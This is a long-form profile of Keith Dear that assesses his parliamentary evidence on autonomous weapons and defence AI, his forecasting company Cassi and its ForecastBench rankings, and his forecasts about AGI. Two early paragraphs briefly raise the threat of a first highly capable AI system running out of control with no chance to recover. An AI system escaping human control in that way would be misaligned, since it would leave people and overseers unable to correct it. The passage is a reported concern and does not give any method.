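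Lord Fairfax asked about the open letter, published the month before, that called for a pause of at least six months in advanced AI development. Dear said the letter was "for the birds" because nobody could have acted on it. He also opposed bringing AI development under government control, which he thought would slow it down and speed up Britain's relative decline. Yet he took the signatories' fear seriously. He said it mattered whether the world could learn from failure. An early disaster with very capable AI, if survivable, might create the political will to impose restrictions, but there would be no second chance if the first such system ran out of control, as the physicist Max Tegmark had argued it might.

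Dear borrowed an image from Tegmark to explain why. People keep tigers in cages, although tigers are stronger, because people are cleverer. He concluded that the thing to fear most in the debate about autonomous weapons was "not the bombs but the intelligence". He thought the signatories were right to worry but had chosen the wrong remedy. However, he offered no remedy for a first failure so catastrophic that there would be no chance to learn from it.

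He was equally sceptical of relying on companies for restraint, though he worked for one. When the Bishop of Coventry quoted a ministry policy statement suggesting that private firms could be a moral check, Dear pointed to the history of the East India Company. He also said that Britain can export advanced weapons fairly freely partly because many buyers lack the training to use them well. A fully autonomous weapon would need no such training, he argued, so the buyer would get something closer to Britain's own capability.

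### What the committees made of his evidence

The Lords committee heard 35 witnesses, according to Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023), and reported in December 2023. In UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), a summary of the report, the committee called for human control at every stage of a weapon's life, particularly when it selects and attacks targets. It also wanted a quick international agreement on autonomous weapons and a ban on those that did not comply with humanitarian law. The committee's position differed greatly from Dear's view that the old rules were enough, although it acknowledged that an agreement might simply clarify how existing law applies.

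The committee's view of the Ministry of Defence's performance was closer to Dear's. He had told it that he was "stumped" when a friend asked him to name a single major AI project that had changed how British forces fight. The committee concluded that the government's aspiration "has not lived up to reality", and UK Parliament's press notice, *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI*, lists procurement reform among the recommendations. But the summary does not mention Dear, and Black had made similar complaints about procurement, so the overlap is weak evidence of Dear's influence.

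The government's position did not rule out his test. In a Lords debate in April 2024, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024), the minister promised that the ministry would "always have context-appropriate human involvement". That promise does not settle whether a person must approve each attack, and a commander who checks a machine and then authorises it to act alone is involved in some sense.

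Dear sent written evidence to a House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee inquiry into military AI, and the full committee cited it repeatedly in its January 2025 report. He argued that the objectives in the Ministry of Defence's AI strategy were so vague that nobody could tell whether it had met them. He said senior leaders praised AI in speeches without specifying what they would buy or when, so companies responded with "'PowerPoint deep'" sales pitches and waited for real contracts. He also noted that the ministry had no formal way to compare Britain's defence AI industry with those of other countries. The committee recommended that the ministry establish one and asked for a plan with measurable actions.

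Dear suggested that the ministry "contract for outcomes", specifying the effect it wants and letting companies decide how to achieve it. He also wanted it to be the first customer for new products, to support small firms between a working prototype and steady sales. The committee proposed a fund for turning successful prototypes into equipment in service. Several other witnesses had made similar points. Payne, who had questioned Dear's reasoning in the Lords, was the inquiry's specialist adviser.

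At the end of the Lords session, Dear recommended moving 6% of the defence budget into emerging technologies every year. Because this version of his 2021 rule applies to the budget rather than to assets, five years of it would move the 30% he had claimed.

### Saving the Royal Air Force

By 2024 Dear doubted that the ministry would change without outside pressure. In Wavell Room's *Saving the Royal Air Force* (2024), he calculated that Britain planned to spend £4.6 billion on drones over ten years, or £460 million a year, about 0.5% of the defence budget expected in 2030. He wrote that "we will lose" if that did not change and war came.

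Dear wanted private prizes, press campaigns and local clubs for drones, modelled on those for aircraft in the 1930s. In 1931 Lady Houston, a wealthy campaigner, gave £100,000 so that the designer R. J. Mitchell could enter the Schneider Trophy seaplane race, which the government had declined to fund. Mitchell's winning aircraft was an ancestor of the Spitfire, and the head of Rolls-Royce said its engineers had learned from the contest in two years what would otherwise have taken six to ten. Newspapers campaigned for a bigger air force, and about 60 flying clubs trained more than 5,000 pilots between 1925 and 1939.

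Clubs could clearly supply trained operators. Prizes are a weaker answer to the problem he had described to Parliament, which was that companies held back because the ministry was not buying. A prize pays for a prototype, and the Commons committee found that the ministry already supported prototypes well.

### The theory of winning

On 25 July 2024 Dear gave a keynote at the Farnborough airshow on what armed forces should build. In his write-up, Fujitsu's *AI in Defence*, he argues that until the First World War soldiers received new weapons and then worked out how to use them, sometimes centuries later. He compared the airshow to a jigsaw puzzle with all the pieces on display but no picture on the box. He wanted armed forces to start with a "theory of winning", an idea of how a future war would be won, and then develop the technology it required.

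One of his examples was Britain's air defence system of 1940, which grew out of work by a scientific committee that Winston Churchill and his adviser Frederick Lindemann had campaigned for. Another was Assault Breaker, a 1978 Pentagon research project on stopping the second wave of a Soviet invasion of Europe. Dear credits it with leading to a new battle doctrine and to equipment including the F-16 fighter and the Apache helicopter. Both aircraft had flown by 1975, so at most the doctrine gave them a new purpose.

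The British example shows the idea's danger as well as its appeal. Dear notes that ministers and many RAF officers resisted buying fighters because they believed that "the bomber always gets through", which was itself a theory of how the next war would be won, and a wrong one. A country therefore needs a way to test its theory before it spends the money, and it could start with the scored predictions that Dear and Hetherington proposed in 2016. In Shephard Media's *Why we need to radically rethink how we plan for a future*, an opinion piece published in partnership with Fujitsu, Dear says that his five-year limit on programmes and his 6% rule are necessary but insufficient without a theory of how the next war will be won.

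### Innovation escape velocity

The keynote's other main idea was "innovation escape velocity", the point at which a country or company has automated innovation and rivals can no longer catch up. AI would improve AI, "self-driving" laboratories would run experiments, design software would turn the results into products, and automated factories would make them. Each stage would speed up the others. "If we win, we may never lose it," Dear said of this advantage, as quoted in Shephard Media's *Seizing the Future*.

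Some of his evidence was weak. He found no mention of self-driving laboratories on Google Scholar in 2018 and 112 results in July 2024, but this measures interest in them more than their capabilities. He also cited McKinsey for the claim that change is now 30 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, at 300 times the scale and with 3,000 times the impact. His opinion piece says ten times as fast, which is the figure consistent with the other two, since 10 × 300 = 3,000.

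A permanent lead also requires more than fast progress. Suppose two countries both double their capability every year and one starts a year ahead. The leader will always be twice as capable, but the follower will reach each level a year later. The leader pulls further away only if being ahead lets it double faster than its rival, and if the rival cannot catch up by copying. Dear argues that automated research would let the leader double faster. He says less about copying, although he observed in the same talk that forces in Ukraine adapt to new technology in about six weeks.

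If Dear is right about the feedback, the race he urged Britain and its allies to win leads towards the runaway intelligence he had warned the Lords about. At Farnborough he treated that intelligence mainly as a prize, and the danger he stressed was that China might reach it first.

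## Founding Cassi and arguing about artificial general intelligence

Dear decided to leave Fujitsu after reading *Deep Utopia* in the summer of 2024, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about what people would live for if machines did everything better than they could. Dear told The NeuralPod, a podcast about machine learning, that he had been talking about such machines for nearly ten years but only then felt they were really coming. He left in March 2025 to set up Cassi. The start-up probably existed in some form before that, because he was publishing essays on its Substack newsletter by October 2024. His King's College London profile, which lists no publications after 2024, already describes him as both Cassi's chief executive and a senior adviser at Fujitsu.

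Profiles of Dear call him Cassi's founder, but he speaks of a co-founder named John. This is evidently John Hetherington, since Dear says the two wrote *Assessing Assessments* together. John traces Cassi's method to Dear's article on killing insurgent leaders. Dear had been involved in the British campaign to capture or kill Taliban leaders, and wanted to know what its planners hoped to achieve and how they would know whether they had succeeded. Cassi now asks its clients the same two questions.

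Dear still serves as a group captain with 601 (Reserve) Squadron, where he leads on science, technology and links with universities. He is Industry and Enterprise Fellow at Clare Hall and holds other fellowships at RUSI, Cambridge's Judge Business School, Oxford's Changing Character of War programme and Exeter University. In 2024 he joined a round table on AI, security and ethics at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, which later took him to Beijing. Only one Chinese company he met there said it was working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that outperforms most or all humans in all cognitive domains. The Chinese were focused on getting existing AI into industry quickly. Dear suspected this made it easier for China to call for restraint on AGI.

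### What Cassi sells

A Cassi client starts by stating a goal precisely enough that anyone can later check whether it was met. Cassi then lists the factors most likely to decide the outcome, estimates the probability of each, and works out how much a change in one would alter the chance of success. It updates these figures as news comes in. Some estimates come from AI and others from the client's staff, whom Cassi scores on accuracy and on how useful their questions are. Dear says the early customers were mostly in government, defence and security, followed by finance and insurance.

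The product is based on the premise that "everything is prediction". Dear reaches for a cup of coffee because he expects it to be cool enough to drink, and if it burns his tongue, he revises that expectation and waits. He thinks a military strategy works the same way on a larger scale, because it is a prediction that certain actions will produce a certain result.

But a decision also depends on what people want. Two ministers could agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to risk a war for an ally. Cassi leaves that choice to the client, who may therefore have to settle the hardest argument before the forecasting begins. Comparing plans is also difficult because the client will carry out only one of them. If Cassi gives plan A a 60% chance of success and plan B 40%, nobody will learn how the rejected plan would have turned out.

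Dear has offered little evidence of results for clients. He told The NeuralPod that Cassi's AI was 75% accurate and people 50%, but he did not describe the questions. If they were yes-or-no questions, random guessing would also be right about half the time. In one case, a client's staff thought an event had a slightly less than even chance of happening, while the AI put the chance at 96%. The staff changed their minds when Cassi showed them how often similar things had happened before. Dear did not say whether the event took place.

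### Scoring two of his own forecasts

When Dear gave evidence to the House of Commons Defence Committee on 3 February 2026, Jesse Norman MP asked the witnesses to rate out of ten how seriously the UK was responding to the threats it faced. Dear answered by giving the government about a 30% chance of carrying out its 2025 plan for the armed forces, the Strategic Defence Review, by 2030.

The usual measure of such a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Dear will score (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if the government carries out the review and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if it does not. Someone who says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

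The score rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe. If Dear thinks the chance is 30%, he should expect an average score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. If he said 10% to sound more decisive, he would expect 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.25, which is worse. Dear says Cassi's scoring system has this property too, so its users cannot gain by gaming it. Marking the SDR forecast will still take some judgement, since he left the verdict to "a reasonable observer".

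His second forecast was a chance of around 20% of "a major conventional war", up from about 10% a few years earlier. He gave no deadline, the omission he and Hetherington had criticised in 2016, so nobody can score the forecast. A 20% chance each year would mean about an 89% chance of at least one such war in ten years, while a 20% chance over ten years would mean only about 2% a year. Dear stressed that this was a personal view and told the MP who had asked that he was welcome to commission a forecast from Cassi.

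### Cassi on the leaderboards

Dear also told MPs that Cassi deployed "genuinely the world's leading model in this domain", ahead of Grok, OpenAI and DeepMind, and that it performed at the level of superforecasters. The best public check of these claims is ForecastBench, a test in which AI systems forecast future events. Half the questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and half from data series such as share prices.

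The standings closest to his testimony, from January 2026, do not fully support him. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds put superforecasters first and Cassi joint second with Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok's Brier score was 0.102, and the superforecasters led by 0.017, or about a year of AI progress at the time. Cassi did beat OpenAI's models as ForecastBench ran them, but partly by using OpenAI models itself. Its system searched for relevant news and then combined forecasts from o3 and GPT-5.

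When Dear testified, Cassi was also competing in a separate tournament for forecasting bots, which ran from 7 January to 15 April. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the ten best bots averaged between 13.2 and 18.9 points on a scale that compares each bot with the rest of the field. Hobbyists built seven of the ten. Cassi's bot came sixth with an average of 14.2, though the margins of error were too wide to rank the top ten with much confidence.

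Cassi's position on ForecastBench improved later in the year. By then the site was reporting a Brier Index. Epoch AI explains that a score of 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess. The index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so before any adjustment for difficulty, Dear's SDR forecast would score 30% if the government carries out the review and 70% if it does not.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, reported in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) that superforecasters led the best AI by 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions in April. On 6 July, superforecasters still ranked first overall with 69.3, but *AI Reaches Human Superforecaster Range* (2026), by Cassi's competitor Lightning Rod, reported that Cassi and several other systems were within the superforecasters' margin of error.

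Ten days later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* named Cassi the top AI system. The institute, which runs ForecastBench, found no statistically significant difference between Cassi's accuracy and the superforecasters' (p = 0.41, well above the usual 0.05 threshold). On market questions, Cassi ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast. In August it led them on those questions by 76.6 to 75.6. Dear's claim had therefore become roughly true about five months after he made it, though for a newer version of the system.

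The human forecasts in the comparison come from 39 superforecasters who made one set of forecasts in July 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that they worked largely alone and barely updated their answers, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and revise theirs. The institute acknowledged that the comparison grows less reliable with time, and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

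The entrants in this contest, including the human forecasters, could see the market's price for each market question. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that copying that price would have scored 70.93 in August, 5.67 points below Cassi and 4.67 below the superforecasters. Most entrants did worse than the price. Cassi's edge over it looks too large to be luck when tested alone (p = 0.004), but not after correcting for testing 527 entrants. Dominus argues that it is fair to test Cassi alone because the institute had already singled it out. But the institute singled it out for its high ranking, which was based on many of the same questions.

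In January, Cassi's system compared each forecast with the market price and reassessed the forecast if the two were far apart, which improved its Brier score by nearly 0.01. A ministry or company weighing a confidential plan usually has no such price. ForecastBench is good evidence that Cassi can build a strong forecasting system, but weaker evidence about the quality of the advice its clients buy.

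### Life under an American AI umbrella

Dear has written about AGI in a series of essays for Cassi's Substack. *In Athena's Arms: War, Wisdom & AGI in the U.K. Defence Review* came out on 14 October 2024, while the SDR was under way. *Faustian Bargain 2.0: Life Under the US AI Umbrella* followed two weeks later, and *Doctor Weirdlove: Or How I Stopped Worrying and Learned to Love AGI* appeared in May 2025.

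He explained the umbrella on The NeuralPod. He argued that weapons, tactics, strategies and diplomacy are all products of intelligence, so a country with smarter AI than its rivals will be better at all of them. If that AI can also improve itself, the country may gain the permanent lead he had described at Farnborough. If the United States got there first, Britain would rely on American AI for protection much as it now relies on American nuclear weapons, and even an ally's protection "is never free". An adversary's AGI could be "completely disastrous". He made the first part of this argument to the Defence Committee, and said that fear of AGI was driving the competition for energy and rare minerals.

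People need intelligence to design a weapon, but they also need factories, fuel and time to build it. Dear partly accepts this. He told MPs that if allies share their models, energy supply will probably be the biggest factor in how much AI a country can use. His account of China also counts against a runaway lead so far, because such a lead should widen, and he said Chinese open models were consistently six to 12 months behind American ones. He also said China could win if American progress levelled off.

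On the podcast, Dear called mass unemployment the most important and most likely consequence of AGI. He argued that once machines outperform people at every mental and physical task, there are "by definition" no jobs left, apart from those sustained by some demand for handmade goods. But if computing power and robots are scarce, their owners will use them where they earn most, and people may keep jobs that a machine could do better, though perhaps for very low pay.

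Dear's dates for AGI depend on the definition. He relies on Metaculus forecasts, which then pointed to 2027 for a weak version, 2029 for an AI that answers any question better than any human, and 2033 for a stricter test. He himself thought AGI was more likely than not within five years. He had also posted that OpenAI's o3 model already was AGI, because he would sooner consult it than phone a friend on a quiz show. That standard is much easier to meet than the definition he gave MPs. He admitted that he had never been able to publish a blog post straight from a model.

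Dear wrongly told the committee that President Biden's memorandum on AI had a clause allowing the US to nationalise any company that reached AGI. The published text, from October 2024, contains no such clause. It directs agencies to adopt AI, test advanced models and protect American AI developers from spies. Dear had been more careful on the podcast, where he said the memorandum hinted "very strongly" at nationalisation and might even state it. Later in the same hearing, Air Marshal Stringer cited Dear for the claim that the American administration had said it could nationalise a critical AI.

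### Year-long tasks by 2029

Dear told MPs that AI could do tasks in 2023 that take a person about 30 seconds, could do hour-long tasks in 2025, and would be able to do tasks that take a full working year by 2029. He said the length of task AI could handle was now doubling every four months instead of every seven.

His arithmetic is correct. A working year is about 2,000 hours, and getting from one hour to 2,000 takes 11 doublings. At four months per doubling, that would take 44 months from March 2025, ending in November 2028. At the older rate of seven months per doubling, it would take until August 2031.

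Progress since then has kept close to his faster rate. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the doubling time was about 3.6 months and that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. At Dear's four-month rate, they would have reached 32 hours by then. At METR's rate, models would go from 27 hours to a working year in about six more doublings, by autumn 2028.

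However, METR counts a task length as reached when a model succeeds half the time, a success rate that few employers would accept from their staff. Most of the tasks also involve software. Dear insisted that he was not mostly talking about coding and that science, robotics and self-driving were on the same path, though METR's figures do not measure this. He used the trend to warn against assuming that military systems would still need crews in 2030, but a model's ability to complete a year-long software project would not show that it could run a warship in a storm.

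He added that everyone who had bet against AI progress had been wrong, and listed chess, Go, poker and the mathematics olympiad as examples. His examples did not include people who had expected AI to advance sooner than it did.

Dear cited one of those bets in his evidence, recalling that in about 2010 Senator Warner and a House committee had required half of all American frontline capabilities to be fully autonomous by 2015. He seems to have had in mind an older, weaker provision in the defence authorisation act for 2001. Senator John Warner championed that provision, which set a goal of making a third of deep-strike aircraft uncrewed by 2010 and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. Remotely controlled aircraft and vehicles counted towards the goal. The US Army fell far short of the vehicle target. Dear wanted Britain's planned defence readiness bill to include a similar quota, but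 the American precedent suggests that legislators can set such a target long before engineers can meet it.

### Forcing change from outside

Dear told the committee he still believed that the Ministry of Defence could not reform itself. The SDR promised to put 10% of the equipment budget into novel technology, but he understood that officials had resisted defining "novel". Without a definition, they could relabel existing projects. The government's defence industrial strategy identified the person accountable for each promise by job title instead of name. He estimated that half of senior civil servants change jobs within two years, so the person who made a promise would often be gone before it was due.

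He wanted Parliament to define novel technology in law and require a "war book", a detailed plan for what every department would do in a war. He also thought the government was making war more likely by announcing that it would be ready in about 2030, since that gives an enemy a reason to attack sooner.

Dear did not think Britain could match the American companies' spending on AI. He recommended "spread betting" on several different designs, in case one of them overtook today's models. His example was Nature Computes Better, a programme at the government research agency ARIA that looks to biology for more efficient computing. But if today's approach reaches AGI by 2030 and the winner keeps its lead, as he forecast, a slower alternative may arrive too late. The bets therefore make most sense if he is wrong about the date or about the winner keeping its lead.

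Sir Hew Strachan, the military historian who set up the Oxford programme where Dear is a fellow, gave evidence beside him and was more cautious about technology. He said old trends in war continue alongside new ones, and no armed force starts from scratch. He thought the debate about drones in Ukraine had distracted people from the country's failure to build an effective conscription system and from the economic war. Britain, he said, had no idea how it would replace casualties on the scale seen in Ukraine.

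Strachan also warned that any scenario planners build "will almost certainly be wrong in its particulars". This poses a difficulty for Dear's advice to settle on a theory of winning before choosing the technology. Strachan still wanted planning, but he put more weight on the ability to adapt quickly when the war turns out differently. Dear's position on equipment was closer to this than his rhetoric suggested. When Mike Martin MP asked whether it was mad to spend decades building crewed submarines, Dear presented the 10% for novel technology as a hedge in case the submarines became obsolete, and did not call for scrapping them.

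Much of what Dear recommended would help his own company. He repeated his call for the ministry to be the first customer for new products, and he wanted the government to use AI forecasting, which Cassi sells, "at scale everywhere". He acknowledged his interest in forecasting: "I would say this, wouldn't I, given what my business does". He and Hetherington had called for scored predictions in 2016, when both were still in uniform, so his business interest does not explain where the ideas came from. It is a better reason to doubt his claim about Cassi's ranking, which MPs could not check during the hearing.
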